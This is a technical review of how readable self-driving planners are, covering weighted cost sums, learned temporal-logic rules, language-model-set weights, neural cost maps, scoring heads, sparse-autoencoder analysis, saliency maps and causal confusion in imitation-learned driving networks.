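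Poursabzi-Sangdeh (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, raises a more awkward problem for Rudin. In the experiments, 3,800 participants saw models that worked identically but differed in how many features they used and in whether their workings were visible. People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when doing so would have helped them. Seeing the workings also made people worse at spotting and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites a related finding by Bell and colleagues that, in two areas of public policy, interpretable models were not necessarily easier to explain than black boxes. These results don't contradict Rudin's point about faithfulness, but they do mean that a faithful explanation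 may not help the person who reads it.

### Limits inside the sum

Real planners have more than three sub-costs. The smallest planner of Sadat and colleagues has 30, while Rudin cites the finding that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. Lipton says that a large enough linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Splitting the decision helps, because a reader can skip every sub-cost on which the two candidates are equal. But many small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. If the cyclist example had 27 more sub-costs, each favouring waiting by 0.03, they would add up to 0.81, more than the 0.6 in favour of passing, and the car would wait. A summary of the three largest contributions would wrongly suggest that the car would pass.

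Thresholds cause a different difficulty, because many sub-costs are zero until the car crosses some limit. Suppose the safe gap is 1.5 metres and the planner squares any shortfall. The clearance sub-cost is then 0.25 for passing at 1 metre, 0.01 at 1.4 metres, and zero at both 1.6 and 3 metres. The clearance weight therefore does not set a fixed penalty per centimetre. Doubling it makes the 1-metre pass much less attractive but gives the planner no reason to prefer 3 metres to 1.6. An engineer who wanted that preference would have to raise the threshold, which does not appear in the list of weights.

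A sub-cost's name can also be a poor guide to its formula. Sadat and colleagues scale their obstacle sub-cost by speed, so it is zero for a stationary car, however close a cyclist is. They did this so that a stopped car would not build up cost when other people crowd it. That's sensible, but someone who had read only the name would expect a high cost for stopping 20 centimetres from a cyclist.

*QuAD* (Biswas, Casas and colleagues, 2024) describes a highway planner from the company Waabi that adds up what the paper calls explainable costs. Its collision cost accumulates the predicted probability of collision over the plan, so the same probability adds more to the cost if it comes early. Two trajectories can therefore have different collision costs even if they are equally likely to hit something. Lipton anticipated this kind of problem when he argued that linear models often need heavily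 engineered inputs to compete with neural networks, and that the engineering makes the inputs harder to understand.

The most serious limit is that the planner can choose only among the candidates it has generated. Suppose the car could also have waited for an oncoming van to go by and then passed the cyclist with a wide gap. With sub-costs of 0, 0.6 and 2, this would cost 1.6, well below the 2.8 for the close pass. If the planner never generated this candidate, it is still true that the car passed closely because waiting cost more. But the missing candidate would be a better explanation, and the weights don't show it.

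Biswas and colleagues call it crucial that the candidates cover a range of manoeuvres, including lane changes, hard braking and small sideways movements around obstacles. Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan (2025), in *FLoRA*, tested the effect of the number of candidates in a system that scores them with learned rules. With the rules unchanged, increasing the number of candidates from 3 to 15 raised the driving score in closed-loop simulation from 0.81 to 0.92, where 1 is the maximum. Going up to 30 candidates added very little. Replacing an expert's scoring rules with the learned ones raised the score only from 0.90 to 0.92. An explanation that covers only the scoring can therefore leave out much of the reason for what the car did.

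### Rules instead of weights

The rules in FLoRA are an alternative readable form. Xiong and colleagues write them in temporal logic, which adds words like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. One learned rule is

¬SpeedLimit → F Overtaking

which means that a plan that breaks the speed limit must at some point overtake another vehicle. Another requires the ride to stay comfortable whenever the time to a possible collision stays safe throughout the plan. In an emergency, this rule leaves the car free to brake as hard as it needs to. A sum with one fixed comfort weight cannot make that exception, because discomfort costs the same in an emergency as on an empty road.

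Each basic statement, such as "the car is in the drivable area", gets a score between −1 and 1. A positive score means true, and a larger number means more confidence. "Always" takes the lowest score over the whole plan and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores and "or" the higher. If a plan scores 0.9 on staying on the road, 0.4 on comfort and −0.2 on speed, and "and" joins all three, the result is −0.2. The short explanation is that the plan broke the speed rule. Good scores elsewhere cannot make up for that violation, whereas in a weighted sum enough progress can outweigh almost anything. However, such rules don't set trade-offs between goals, so they don't show how much delay the planner would accept for a bit more comfort.

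Learning the rules is difficult because the recordings contain only good driving. A rule that accepts everything, such as "the car is in its lane or it isn't", fits the recordings perfectly, so training gradually tightens the thresholds and favours "and" over "or". When Xiong and colleagues switched off either of these, every rule the system learned for following another car was trivial. How strict the rules are therefore depends partly on the engineers' settings, much as maximum-margin weights depend on the required margin. Still, the learned thresholds look reasonable. The limit for comfortable forward acceleration was 1.1 m/s², close to the 1.23 m/s² from an earlier user study.

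The full system has 63 conditions, 20 requirements on the car's motion and 124 rules. Anyone can read one rule, but 124 are well beyond the seven plus or minus two items a person can keep in mind, and even the 13 rules for stopping are a lot. The wording of the rules also depends on the data. In scenes with little overtaking, the rule about speeding sometimes turned into a plain speed limit. The readable rules are a rounded version of what the system learned. During training, each connection can be a mixture of "and" and "or", but the program that writes out the rules keeps whichever has the larger weight. Xiong and colleagues don't report how often this rounding would change a decision.

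The rules scored 0.92 at choosing trajectories, against 0.79 for a neural network that rated the same candidates. This result also supports Rudin's argument. But the simulation supplied the real movements of other vehicles for the next four seconds, which a car on the road would have to predict.

### Changing a weight

Someone who understands a weight should be able to change it and predict the result. Suppose an engineer raises the clearance weight in the cyclist example from 4 to 6, hoping for a wider pass. With only the two original candidates to choose from, the car waits instead of passing. To predict this, the engineer would have needed to know the candidates as well as the weights.

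*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a system that lets passengers change the weights by saying what they want. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, receives the passenger's wish, a description of each cost term and some rules of thumb. It then sets a target speed and picks a whole number from 1 to 10 for each of six weights, which cover speed, acceleration, steering rate, steering angle, lane position and collision risk. A program scales these numbers using values that an expert chose. The language model describes the planned change in everyday words, and the passenger, who never sees the weights, has to approve this description before the change takes effect.

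The team tried eight wishes in a simulated merge into traffic, with no human participants. Four of them show the pattern:

| Wish | Acceleration weight | Target speed (m/s) | Average speed (m/s) | Average acceleration (m/s²) | Average steering rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger feels dizzy | 7 | 10 | 3.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Drive normally | 5 | 10 | 3.50 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Be conservative | 6 | 10 | 3.14 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
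| Very late, be quick | 2 | 20 | 3.52 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

The weights changed as expected. The dizzy passenger got the highest acceleration weight of the four, which penalises acceleration most. But the car accelerated and steered slightly more sharply than when asked to drive normally, although it went more slowly. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues conclude that comfort-oriented wishes led to lower acceleration and steering rates, but their figures for this passenger contradict that. The conservative car accelerated as hard, on average, as the one in a hurry. The car in a hurry drove only 0.02 metres per second faster than in normal driving, because the surrounding traffic set the pace, and it steered much more sharply. These differences are mostly small and come from a single scene, so some may be noise. A stronger language model might choose better weights, but the choices here were mostly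 reasonable, and the unexpected results came from how the planner used them.

Raising one weight also has the same effect on decisions as lowering all the others. The weight on collision risk was 5 both for normal driving and for the dizzy passenger, but the weight on acceleration rose from 5 to 7 for the dizzy passenger. The planner would therefore accept 40% more collision risk to avoid the same amount of acceleration. The extra risk is limited by a separate, very large penalty that applies whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 5%, and the language model can't change that penalty. But the description for the dizzy passenger mentioned only gentler turns and no sudden acceleration, not the change in risk.

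In another test, the car had to join a road from a ramp while another vehicle did not make room. The language model set the weights from a written description of the situation, which stated, prematurely, that the car had already joined the lane and faced no immediate risk of collision. The car crashed. Only one of its six weights differed from those for normal driving; the acceleration weight was 3 instead of 5. The team did not try the normal weights in this scene, so they might also have led to a crash. Either way, it is hard to see how anyone could have spotted the danger from the six weights. The merge succeeded when the car used a more cautious set of weights first and switched to this set after joining the lane.

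### Tests on people

A few studies have tested whether explanations of this kind help people. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained simple driving programs on a simulated highway, each with different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. Some of the 127 participants saw bars showing how much of each reward the program expected from each action. The others saw only videos of it driving. The bars made people significantly better at identifying the program's priorities, but no more confident or satisfied.

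*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) used the same highway and added videos of what would have happened if the program had chosen differently. The 115 participants had to say which of two rewards a program cared about more. On average, people who saw only ordinary videos got 31% right, compared with 45% for those shown reward bars, 42% for those shown what-if videos, and 64% for those shown both. The named quantities therefore helped, but people who had them without the what-if videos were still wrong more often than right. The group with ordinary videos gave the highest average satisfaction rating, although the differences were not significant. In a follow-up with 49 people, the combination again produced the most correct answers, but 26 people ranked it last.

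These bars also differ from the contributions in the cyclist table because they show a neural network's estimates of future rewards, while the table splits the cost of a trajectory that the planner has already worked out in full.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a more realistic driving planner. Its program rewinds a scene, simulates many ways it could have continued, and compares the rewards in the runs where the car changed lanes with those in the runs where it didn't. It then explains, for example, that the car changed lanes to reach its goal sooner. Participants rated these explanations at least as highly as ones written by people, and the explanations increased their trust in autonomous vehicles. But people can like an explanation without learning from it, and neither result shows that anyone became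 better at predicting the car. *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022), which also explains a driving planner's decisions, left its user study for future work.

Sukkerd and colleagues come closest to testing a weighted sum on people. Their participants judged whether a robot's plan was the best one available for a given set of preferences. Explanations of the trade-offs between named costs made participants significantly better at this, and more confident. This is good evidence that such explanations can help people check a planner, though the study used an indoor robot with only three costs.

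Like Sadat and colleagues before them, the designers of newer car planners mostly assert that their planners are interpretable and seldom test this on people. Biswas and colleagues evaluated how well and how fast their planner drives, and Xiong and colleagues measured the complexity of their rules by counting them. None of these studies showed the cost contributions from a real car's planner to the engineers who tune it or to the car's passengers. Researchers could run such a test without much difficulty by showing engineers the contributions behind a hundred decisions, changing one weight, and asking them to predict which decisions will change.

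## Planners that mix named costs with neural networks

The cost splits in the cyclist example work because a person can read every sub-cost and weight. In many planners, a neural network supplies the weights, the cost itself, or the description of the street from which the planner calculates the sub-costs. These planners fall between weighted sums and end-to-end imitation, and they become less readable with each part the network supplies.

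### Fixed weights over a learned scene

Even the simplest weighted-sum planner depends on neural networks, because it gets the cyclist's position from perception software. Suppose the software places the cyclist half a metre too close to the kerb, so the planner calculates that passing would leave a gap of 1 metre when the real gap would be half a metre. The safe gap is 1.5 metres, the clearance sub-cost is the shortfall in metres, and the weights are 4 for clearance, 1 for comfort and 0.5 for lost progress, as before. Passing then costs 2.8 and waiting costs 3.4, so the car passes. With the correct position, passing would have cost 4.8 and the car would have waited.

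An investigator who checks the planner's log will find no error, because the multiplication is right and lost progress did outweigh clearance. The mistake is in the 0.5 that the planner multiplied by 4, and the investigator can't detect it from the weights.

The total cost can also leave out a road user entirely. Biswas and colleagues point out that most perception software passes the planner only the objects it detects with enough confidence. If the threshold is 50%, a cyclist with a 40% estimated probability of being there adds nothing to any sub-cost. Their planner, QuAD, replaces the list of objects with a network that estimates the probability that something will occupy a given point at a given moment. QuAD queries the network about points in and around the car's future positions. The same cyclist then adds 40% as much to the collision cost as one who is certain to be there.

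Biswas and colleagues trained this network first, froze it, and then learned the weights by imitating an expert. The occupancy estimates therefore remain estimates of where things are, unlike DIPP's predictions, which training could change to bring the plan closer to the human's. The expert was another planner with access to the true state of every vehicle in the simulator, so QuAD's weights may be good for driving, but they aren't evidence of what human drivers care about.

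In simulation, QuAD collided in 2.1% of about 200 difficult highway scenes. Two comparison systems also combined predicted occupancy with a planner that scores sampled trajectories, but they used different networks to predict the occupancy. One collided in 6.8% of the scenes and the other in 30.5%. A reader would have had little chance of telling from the weights which systems collided more often.

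### Weights that change with the situation

Rosbach and colleagues had earlier fitted separate weights for straight and winding roads, which meant deciding in advance which kinds of road to distinguish. *Driving Style Encoder* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a network to set the weights. In each planning cycle, the network takes in the 15 named features of every candidate trajectory, together with its steering and acceleration, and outputs 15 weights for the next cycle. The planner averages the last few outputs to keep the weights from changing abruptly. Training uses the maximum-entropy method to calculate how each weight should change, with an extra step that passes this correction back to the network's parameters.

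Rosbach and colleagues tested this on streets in central Hamburg, with prediction of other road users' intentions switched off. In sharp turns, the network's weights brought the planned trajectory 21% closer to the human's than did a method that blends a few learned sets of weights. Across most of the route, the network's weights did about as well as weights fitted separately to each known situation. They did worse than both alternatives in simple lane following, where they varied widely from one planning cycle to the next. The team suggests that this variation hurt performance.

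A planner with fixed weights that accepts two units of delay to avoid one unit of harsh braking makes that trade-off on every street, whereas a network can change the trade-off at each planning cycle. A person can still calculate exactly how much each cost contributed to a decision. But if the car passes one cyclist and waits behind the next because the clearance weight rose from 4 to 6, that breakdown doesn't show why the weight rose. The unstable weights in lane following are also hard to interpret as a driver's priorities, which are unlikely to change much while following a lane. Some of that variation is probably noise, or compensation for something the 15 features leave out.

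*DTPP*, by Huang, Karkus and colleagues (2023), also weights some features that have no names. Its network sets ten weights for each situation. Four apply to the car's jerk, acceleration, speed and sideways acceleration. One applies to a closeness feature, which adds up exp(−0.2d²) over the other road users, where d is the distance to each. A road user adds 0.82 at one metre, 0.45 at two metres and less than 0.01 at five. The remaining five weights apply to numbers that another network computes from the other road users' relative positions, headings and speeds, and nobody chose what these numbers should measure.

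Huang and colleagues removed parts of this cost function and retrained the planner. They tested each version in 200 simulated 15-second scenes in which other vehicles reacted, and scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Version of DTPP | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.898 |
| Without the closeness feature | 0.865 |
| Same weights in every situation | 0.850 |
| Without the five unnamed features | 0.797 |

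Removing the unnamed features hurt performance by far the most. This is to be expected, because the closeness formula depends only on distance. It gives a parked van and a cyclist swerving towards the car the same cost at two metres, so most of the planner's information about interaction must be in the unnamed features, which nobody can interpret.

Training the predictions and costs together also raised the score, from 0.819 with separate training to 0.898. But the version without the unnamed features, which drove worst, predicted other road users' positions three seconds ahead with about 14% less error than the complete version. As with DIPP, joint training therefore makes it harder to treat the predicted scene as simply a forecast of what other road users will do.

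PDM, a rule-based planner, scored 0.915 in the same test, so these results don't prove that good driving needs cost terms that people can't interpret. However, Huang and colleagues note that PDM's designers had optimised it heavily for this benchmark.

*A Hybrid Approach to Automated Driving* (Rosbach, 2024) describes later work on situation-dependent weights, which uses networks with attention mechanisms meant to keep the car's behaviour consistent while the weights change. The thesis then proposes a network that directly predicts values for places on the road, leaving comfort, safety and interaction with others only implicit in those values.

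### A cost for every place and moment

The best-known planner of that sort is an older one, NMP, which Zeng, Luo and colleagues first presented in 2019 and describe in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2021). Its network takes in laser scans and a map, and outputs a cost for every 20-centimetre square in an area of about 140 by 80 metres. It does this for each of seven moments over the next three seconds, producing nearly two million costs per plan. The planner generates candidate trajectories, adds up the costs of the squares each one passes through at those moments, and picks the one with the lowest total.

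Colouring these costs in on a map shows which places the planner avoids and when, but not why. In the cyclist scene, the map might show a high-cost strip just to the left of the bicycle, one and a half seconds from now. The cost could be high because the cyclist might swerve, because the centre line is solid there, or because the recorded drivers rarely went there.

Each cost depends only on where the car is at one moment, so the sum of the costs can't directly penalise harsh braking. Comfort depends instead on which trajectories the planner generates, and these include braking at up to 5 m/s².

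Zeng and colleagues trained the network with a maximum-margin objective, adding a constant to the required margin for alternative trajectories that collided or broke a traffic rule. The constant reduced, from 1.40% to 0.78%, the share of test cases in which the planned trajectory overlapped with another vehicle within three seconds. In a weighted sum, part of the engineers' decision about how bad a collision is would appear in the collision weight, but here it is spread over two million numbers.

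Zeng and colleagues call their planner interpretable in the paper's title. They support this by showing pictures of the cost map and measuring how accurately the network detects vehicles and predicts their movements, which it does as a side task. Biswas and colleagues later objected that the planner does not use these detections when it chooses a trajectory, so the detections can't explain the choice. Three people worked on both papers, so this is partly a criticism of their own earlier work.

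NMP's results support the objection. A version that never learned to detect vehicles had nearly the same collision rate as one that did (1.42% against 1.40%). Neither version used the constant for broken rules. The display could therefore show a cyclist in the right place while the costs around the cyclist are wrong.

Dropping named costs did seem to produce better plans in 2019. The full planner's 0.78% compares with 1.72% for an imitation network with the same inputs and 2.21% for a hand-designed cost map. But the hand-designed map was crude, with one cost for detected objects, one for the roads the car could take and one for everything else. Biswas and colleagues later returned to named costs with QuAD. In their difficult highway scenes, QuAD collided in 2.1% and NMP in 14.2%. The size of that gap deserves some caution because they both built QuAD and chose the test. Still, named costs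 on top of a good network were at least competitive.

Abouelazm and colleagues returned to unnamed costs in 2026, but computed them only for places the car can reach. Their planner samples 512 feasible trajectories and predicts six ways the scene could develop. A network outputs a cost between 0 and 100 for each trajectory at each moment in each future. The planner uses the highest cost among the six futures for the first second and the probability-weighted average after that. Suppose there are only two futures, and passing the cyclist costs 10 if the cyclist rides straight on (90% likely) and 80 if the cyclist swerves (10% likely). Passing then costs 80 during the first second and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 80 = 17 after that.

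An engineer can thus see which future gave a plan its high cost, which NMP doesn't offer. The engineer still can't see why the network gives a swerve a cost of 80. The planner sorts its samples into 16 groups with similar intentions, blends the low-cost ones within each group, and picks the best blend. It never scores the blended trajectory, so the cost assigned to the path the car drives is an estimate based on the samples that were blended.

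Abouelazm and colleagues tested whether high costs indicate danger by measuring how often an unsafe candidate trajectory, one that collides or leaves the road, had a higher cost than a safe one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 86% on held-out scenes from nuScenes, the public dataset they had trained on. It fell to 63% on recordings from German roads, so a low cost is poor evidence that a trajectory is safe in unfamiliar surroundings. The planner still had the lowest collision rate of the three systems compared on those recordings.

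When the training margin no longer included distance from the human driver's path, the costs became slightly better at identifying danger, but the car's plans collided more often on both datasets. The most useful cost for planning combines danger with difference from human driving, and nobody can tell from its value how much comes from each.

The design still lets engineers override the network's costs for a named reason. If a traffic signal transmits that it is red, a hand-written rule can raise to 100 the cost of every trajectory that enters the junction. That rule fully explains why the planner rejects those trajectories.

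### Networks that output named scores

Another way to keep named costs is to train a network to predict them. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a fixed list of up to 8,192 trajectories, made by grouping 700,000 recorded ones. For each trajectory, the network estimates how closely it resembles what a human would do. Separate output heads estimate whether it would avoid collisions that are the car's fault, stay on the road, keep a sufficient time margin before any possible collision, be comfortable and make progress. To train these heads, the team simulated every listed trajectory in every training scene, using the true positions of everything around the car, and scored the results with a rule-based program. When driving, the network uses only sensor data.

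These names come from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving in which the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. It marks a plan with this formula:

score = no collision × on the road × right direction × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

Each quantity lies between 0 and 1. A plan that leaves the road gets zero, however well it does otherwise. The terms inside the bracket trade off at fixed rates. For example, a comfortable plan that makes 60% of the possible progress gets 10/12, the same as an uncomfortable plan that makes full progress. The benchmark's designers chose these rates themselves rather than fitting them to anyone's driving.

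Hydra-MDP combines its predictions in a related but different way. It picks the trajectory with the lowest value of

−[w₁ log(human-likeness) + w₂ log(no collision) + w₃ log(on the road) + w₄ log(5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress)]

Li and colleagues chose the four weights by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best. The best values lay between 0.01 and 0.1 for w₁, 0.1 and 1 for w₂ and w₃, and 1 and 10 for w₄. They conclude that rule-based scores have to take priority over imitation. They also describe the weights as correcting for how imperfectly the network has learned each score. A weight may therefore be high because the network predicts that score reliably, rather than because anyone considers that aspect of driving important.

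Because the combination is explicit, readers can calculate which trajectory the planner will choose, and the result can be surprising. Suppose w₂ = 0.5 and w₄ = 5, both within the published ranges, and two trajectories have perfect scores for time to collision and comfort and equal scores for human-likeness and staying on the road. The first makes half the possible progress and has a no-collision score of 0.99. The second makes full progress but has a no-collision score of only 0.2. The relevant terms add up to −11.25 for the first and −11.62 for the second. The planner picks the lower total, so it chooses the second trajectory despite its high predicted risk of a collision. NAVSIM's formula would rank the first higher, at 0.78 to 0.2. In practice, a trajectory heading for a crash should also get a poor time-to-collision score, and if that score were zero, the planner would choose the first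 trajectory. The protection against crashing therefore comes largely from the time-to-collision head rather than the no-collision head.

Separate heads also improved the driving. A version of Hydra-MDP that learned only the overall score got 80.2 out of 100, while the version with separate heads got 83.0, or 85.7 after the weights were tuned. Li and colleagues also tried calculating costs from the objects that the network had detected, which is easier to trace. In a smaller version of the system, this raised the score of a purely imitating planner only from 79.7 to 79.9, whereas the heads raised it to 82.6. The heads are harder to trace, however. A head called "no collision" predicts the marking program's result from whatever in the images helps with that prediction, rather than measuring the distance between the car and a detected cyclist.

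Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, extended the design into GTRS, which won a later NAVSIM challenge. GTRS scores the fixed list together with 100 trajectories that a second network generates for the scene. The scores don't show why the second network generated those 100, just as DIPP's weights did not show why it produced its starting plan. The winning entry also combined the scores of six separately trained models. The design is still in use. *TrajMoE* (2025) builds directly on GTRS, and *SparseDriveV2* (2026) relies on scoring alone, rating paths and speed profiles separately before it rates the most promising combinations.

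### Looking behind the names

A head's name describes what engineers trained it to predict, but finding out what it relies on requires looking inside the network. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) does this for GTRS and for iPad, a planner that gradually refines a set of proposed trajectories and mainly predicts their overall score.

Just before the scoring step, the network represents each candidate trajectory as a list of numbers. A single number in this list rarely means anything by itself, because the network uses the same few numbers to represent many patterns. For example, in a list of three numbers, a car ahead might add (1, 0, 1) and a yellow road marking might add (0, 1, 1). If the car pattern has strength 2 and the marking pattern has strength 1, the list is (2, 1, 3). The third number depends on both patterns, so nobody could interpret it on its own.

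A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the patterns. It is a second network with two parts. An encoder E turns the list x into a longer or differently organised list z of features, most of which must be zero. A decoder D then rebuilds x from the few active features. Training makes the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original by minimising

‖x − D·E(x)‖²

In the small example, a successful autoencoder would output "2 of the first pattern, 1 of the second". People have to name the patterns afterwards, and some may not correspond to anything that has a name. An engineer can also set the amount of a pattern to zero and pass the rebuilt list on to the rest of the planner. Without the car pattern, the list would become (0, 1, 1).

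Motzkus and Bernhard chose an autoencoder with 256 features, 64 of which can be active at once. It reproduced 99.5% of the variation in GTRS's internal vectors, but inserting it into the planner lowered the benchmark score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the missing 0.5% mattered for driving. It is also hard for a person to take in 64 active features per trajectory.

They named each feature mainly by looking at the scenes where it was most active. Some groups of features responded to junctions and lane markings, others to straight roads or to a vehicle in front. They also traced features back to the camera images and removed inputs to see what changed. When they removed iPad's rear camera, none of the features changed, and they found no sign that the planner used that camera. This matters because the car is supposed to change lanes, and the planner's scores would not have revealed the problem.

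Motzkus and Bernhard then replaced the activity of the most promising features with its average value and measured how much the output of each GTRS head changed. Features for a car ahead affected the collision heads, as one would hope, especially for trajectories that would have hit the car. But they also affected every other head. Feature 58, for example, influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. Their explanation is that a car close in front often means a junction or a queue at a light, so the network learned to use the car as a clue.

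Feature 58's influence is well established, because changing it changed the output. Its label is less certain. If a close car in front usually appears at junctions, the feature might respond to the whole scene, including the traffic light. Erasing only the car from the images would help to settle this. The clue did little measurable harm, since GTRS already scored 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights. Harm would be more likely when the self-driving car reaches a red light with no car ahead, and an average over the whole benchmark could easily hide that.

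The same head's score can be misread in another way. It is highest when the scene has no traffic light, because no violation is possible. That is correct under the benchmark's definition, but an investigator who finds a traffic-light score of 0.99 in a log might conclude that the car detected a green light. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future models predict violations instead, so that a high output corresponds to something visible in the scene.

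Finally, they used the autoencoder to change how GTRS drives. They switched off features 59, 71 and 177 in every scene.

| Benchmark measure | Autoencoder inserted | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
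| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The new overall score is also higher than the original planner's 0.524, and it required no retraining. The car drove more cautiously. Its progress score fell by about 16%, but it had fewer collisions and stayed on the road much more reliably.

This result is weaker evidence that engineers now understand GTRS than it looks. Motzkus and Bernhard picked feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it and also influenced many heads. They did not pick the features because anyone had identified what they meant, so the experiment is closer to finding a setting that improves the planner than to correcting a known mistake. They report no comparison with switching off other influential features, or with giving progress less weight when combining the heads, which might have produced a similar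 increase in caution. The score also depends on the autoencoder. A larger one, with 1,024 features and nothing switched off, scored 0.552, which is above the original planner. Switching off the three features produced a bigger gain than that, so the gain is probably not an accident, but only part of it may be related to what those features represent.

The traffic-light result matters more for interpretability because it shows that an output's name may not describe what causes it. In a weighted sum, the traffic-light sub-cost comes from a formula, and an engineer can check that the formula includes the traffic light. The GTRS head with the same label has only a statistical connection to traffic lights. An engineer could therefore correctly calculate how much each head contributed to GTRS's decision and still be wrong about why the car stopped.

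Motzkus and Bernhard themselves make the good argument for named heads that they could find the problem because GTRS has a separate output for traffic lights. It was obvious what should drive that output, and feature 58 didn't fit. In a planner like iPad, which mainly predicts the overall score, the same feature would only have appeared to make some trajectories better and others worse, and a car in front should affect scores that way. Engineers can also check each named head against the marking program, scene by scene, which is impossible for DTPP's unnamed features or a single square of NMP's cost map.

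## What can be read inside an end-to-end imitator

Motzkus and Bernhard could spot a problem with GTRS's traffic-light score because the planner had an output labelled as that score. A network trained only by behaviour cloning has no such outputs. Training only reduces the average squared distance between its path and the human driver's, an objective that would be the same whether the recordings came from patient or hurried drivers. The difference between the drivers would be spread over millions of parameters, none of which is the weight given to a second's delay.

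The copied path may not suit anyone's priorities. Suppose half of the recorded drivers stay behind a cyclist and half move two metres out to pass, in situations the network can't tell apart. The output with the lowest average squared error is then one metre out, which no driver chose and which may be the most dangerous option.

Researchers have tried other ways to interpret end-to-end imitators. They have highlighted the parts of the image that affect the output, removed inputs to see what changes, trained networks to produce explanations in words, and searched the networks' internal activity for patterns that people can name.

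### Heat maps over the camera image

A heat map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The simplest kind shows |∂u/∂xⱼ| for each pixel xⱼ, which is how much the steering u would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

In 2017, Mariusz Bojarski and a team at NVIDIA made maps to show which parts of the image influenced PilotNet, a network that steered a car from front-camera images. The maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and parked cars, although nobody had labelled these in the training data. Shifting only the highlighted pixels sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the remaining pixels had much less effect. In the same year, Jinkyu Kim and John Canny trained a steering network that gives each image region an attention weight. They then masked the highlighted regions and removed from the map any whose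 masking did not change the output.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues found a more basic problem in 2018. They replaced the learned parameters of image classifiers with random numbers and drew the maps again. The networks could no longer recognise anything, so maps of what they had learned should have changed completely, but with some popular methods they barely changed. Those methods were largely tracing edges in the picture, and the results look convincing because objects have edges. Simple gradient maps did change, so the finding counts against particular methods, not all heat maps. It also shows why experiments like the one with shifted pixels are necessary.

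Even an accurate saliency map shows which parts of the image the network is sensitive to, but not why. If the map highlights a bicycle, the network might be slowing down for it, steering around it, or treating it as a sign of a narrow street. The map also covers only the image, while many driving networks receive other inputs, including the car's recent motion.

### Signs that only accompany the right action

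Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described in 2019 how extra information can make an imitator drive worse. In their example, the camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" predicts the driver's recorded actions almost perfectly, but it is useless on the road because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. They called this problem, in which the network relies on something that accompanies the right action without being a reason for it, causal confusion. Elluswamy's worry about spurious correlations at Tesla is much the same.

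Recordings alone can't reveal the mistake because both rules fit them. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained a network that could work with different subsets of its inputs, then found the right subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert.

The car's own past motion is a more ordinary shortcut than the dashboard light. A driver who has followed a cyclist at 15 km/h for two seconds will usually still be doing so half a second later, so a network that continues the recent motion will be right most of the time, but wrong when the driver pulls out. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas et al., 2026) cites two earlier studies in which past motion alone was enough for high scores on open-loop benchmarks.

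In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this directly. They trained general-purpose image-and-text models to plan, using about 50,000 recorded driving situations, and varied the models' inputs. The scores below are out of 100 at a three-second horizon. In the closed-loop test, the other traffic did not react to the car.

| Inputs and output | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
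|---|---|---|
| Cameras, own motion and route; gives reasons, then a path | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Cameras, own motion and route; gives only a path | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Own motion and route, no cameras; gives only a path | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Cameras only; gives reasons, then a path | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The planner without cameras did as well as the others, although it could not have detected a cyclist. This is partly because three seconds of driving are often easy to predict from the previous few. But Song and colleagues also changed the inputs of planners that did have cameras. They added a false sideways velocity, equal to 10% of the car's speed, to one planner's reported motion. The end of its planned path moved by 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as the false velocity would have carried the car, even though the images showed the car's true heading. When they mirrored the car's past motion from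 left to right, the plan changed direction too. In every case they inspected, the planner's written reasons still supported the original direction.

Other driving models depend more on their cameras. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports that blanking the cameras of four such models moved their planned paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. Reliance on past motion therefore has to be measured separately for each network.

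Weighted-sum planners are less prone to causal confusion. A dashboard light can't affect the total cost unless somebody writes a sub-cost that includes it, although the perception networks that feed the sub-costs can still pick up misleading cues. An engineer has to run experiments to find out which inputs a cloned network relies on, and has to think of the right input to remove.

### Reasons given in words

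Some recent models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and output both a text explanation and a path. For example, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 might output that it will move left because a cyclist is ahead, and then output a path. Any passenger can understand that explanation, but it is faithful only if the cyclist actually caused the model to choose that path.

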